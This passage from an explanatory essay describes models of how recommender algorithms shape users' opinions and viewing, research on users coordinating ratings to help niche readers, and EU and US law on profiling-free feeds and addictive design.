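If she doesn't read it, only the first two influences remain, and they draw her back towards her original opinion. Suppose she starts at −1, α is 0.3, β is 0.2, and the platform keeps recommending articles at 1. If she reads them all, her opinion moves to 0, then 0.2, and eventually settles at 0.25, so she goes from firm opponent to mild supporter. If she then stops reading, her opinion falls to −0.5 at the next step and −0.8 at the one after.

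In another of their strategies, she stays on the platform and cuts back only when her opinion has moved further than she is willing to accept, and she ends up within that limit. This works because the model assumes that she returns to her original opinion when left alone, but the experiment on X found no such return when people switched off the algorithm. She also has to notice that her opinion is moving, which is difficult if the change feels like learning.

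A customer may instead want to change what the system shows her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a customer whose reflective side decides whether to start a video and whose impulsive side decides how long she watches. The system maximises viewing time. It has information on how each type of customer behaves and uses her choices to infer her type.

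Take the clear and padded tent videos again, and suppose the system shows the padded kind by default because most other customers are happy with it. Ines can get the clear kind by refusing every padded video, but each refusal costs her the 4 points of value that she would have got from it. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of videos she takes into account must be greater than

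(value of the better kind) / (value of the better kind − value of the tempting kind).

For Ines this is 6 / (6 − 4) = 3. If the padded videos were worth 5.5 to her, it would be 12. The closer the padded videos come in value to what she really wants, the more patience she needs, although she also has less to gain. People who don't look that far ahead watch whatever the system is designed to promote.

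A button for signalling lack of interest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. It identifies her type, so she no longer has to refuse every padded video. If pressing it loses her half a point, the threshold in the example falls from 3 videos to about 2.4. This is a good argument for simple controls, but only if the system responds to them. The model assumes that customers know what each video is worth to them and that the system does respond, but Mozilla found that YouTube's "Not interested" button did little.

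Some people use their clicks to help others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also examines when this can help people with unusual tastes.

One model of a recommender keeps the strongest patterns in a table of ratings and discards the weak ones. If m people each give a rating of r to n items and nobody else rates those items, the strength of the pattern is r√(mn). Suppose 90 people give a rating of 1 to each of ten popular books, and ten other people do the same for ten niche books. The strengths are 30 and 10. A system that can learn only patterns stronger than 15 will ignore the niche readers' tastes and recommend them popular books.

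Readers in the majority can help those with niche tastes by rating a niche book higher than they think it deserves. The increase must be large enough for the system to learn the niche readers' preferences, but not so large that it treats the majority as niche readers too and gives them worse recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues give conditions under which some people get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones, and an algorithm for finding a suitable rating.

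They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, where people record what they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it as if 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had also added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed.

Organising that many readers would be hard in practice, and a publisher could use the same technique with fake accounts. Such a campaign may also benefit the platform, because the extra ratings count as engagement and could make the algorithm that users are protesting against look more successful.

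### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives people some control over recommenders. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, people must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like.

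Disclosure has limits, because the systems keep changing. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that several models together produce the feed and that the models and their inputs change often. A customer could read the whole description and still not know how much a minute of viewing counts compared with a favourable survey answer.

A feed without profiling is a stronger remedy, but it may be a worse product, since Alibaba's customers bought far less when the company stopped using their data. Some of the lost purchases may have been worth little to them, but many were probably of things they wanted but couldn't find. Few people are likely to choose such a feed if it is the only alternative to full personalisation.

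A user's choice to turn off personalisation also has to last. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had offered a feed without profiling, but switched users back to the personalised one when they left and came back. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice. For children, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, though platforms don't have to follow them.

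The Commission has also used the Act against features that keep people watching. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. A preliminary finding isn't a final decision, and the company can respond to it.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The new ban would cover every business with an online interface, including a shop like Ines's that sells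 its own goods. The ban would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposed Act treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then cover a design that manipulates people into watching for longer, even if they never buy anything. The Commission's own assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal contains only narrower rules on minors and sensitive data such as health, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

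The late-night headlamp offer would be a hard case for the EU's planned law on dark patterns. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives false claims that a product is almost sold out as an example of what the law would ban. A countdown clock for an offer that really ends at midnight makes no false claim, so a regulator would have to argue that showing it to Ines when she was most likely to give in was itself manipulative.

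The proposal also deals with addictive design and would add an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The term "addictive design" also appears in the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online. Before these two proposals, it had never appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

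In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much work to users. The experiment with time limits gives some support to both sides. Most people who had the tool used it, but researchers had guided them through setting it up, and fewer people would probably use a switch that a company hides in a menu.

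The Commission estimates in its assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The actual reduction will depend on how many people use the switches and how companies redesign their services around them.

American states have concentrated on children. A 2024 California law requires companies to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed", one that selects posts using data about the user. New York passed a similar law the same year. Technology companies argue that such laws restrict free speech, because choosing which posts to show is a form of expression. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the California law, but it didn't settle whether a personalised feed counts as speech.

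Lawsuits have also begun to make companies pay for past designs, as in Meta's settlement with the states and the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google. Damages give a company a reason to avoid features that juries dislike, such as autoplay, but leave open what its ranking system should maximise instead.

Australia has considered an off switch for the algorithm. Trattner thinks an on-off switch is not enough and suggests testing what controls do over time, such as whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears. A regulator could run these tests much as Mozilla did, with volunteers and a control group, and without access to the company's code.
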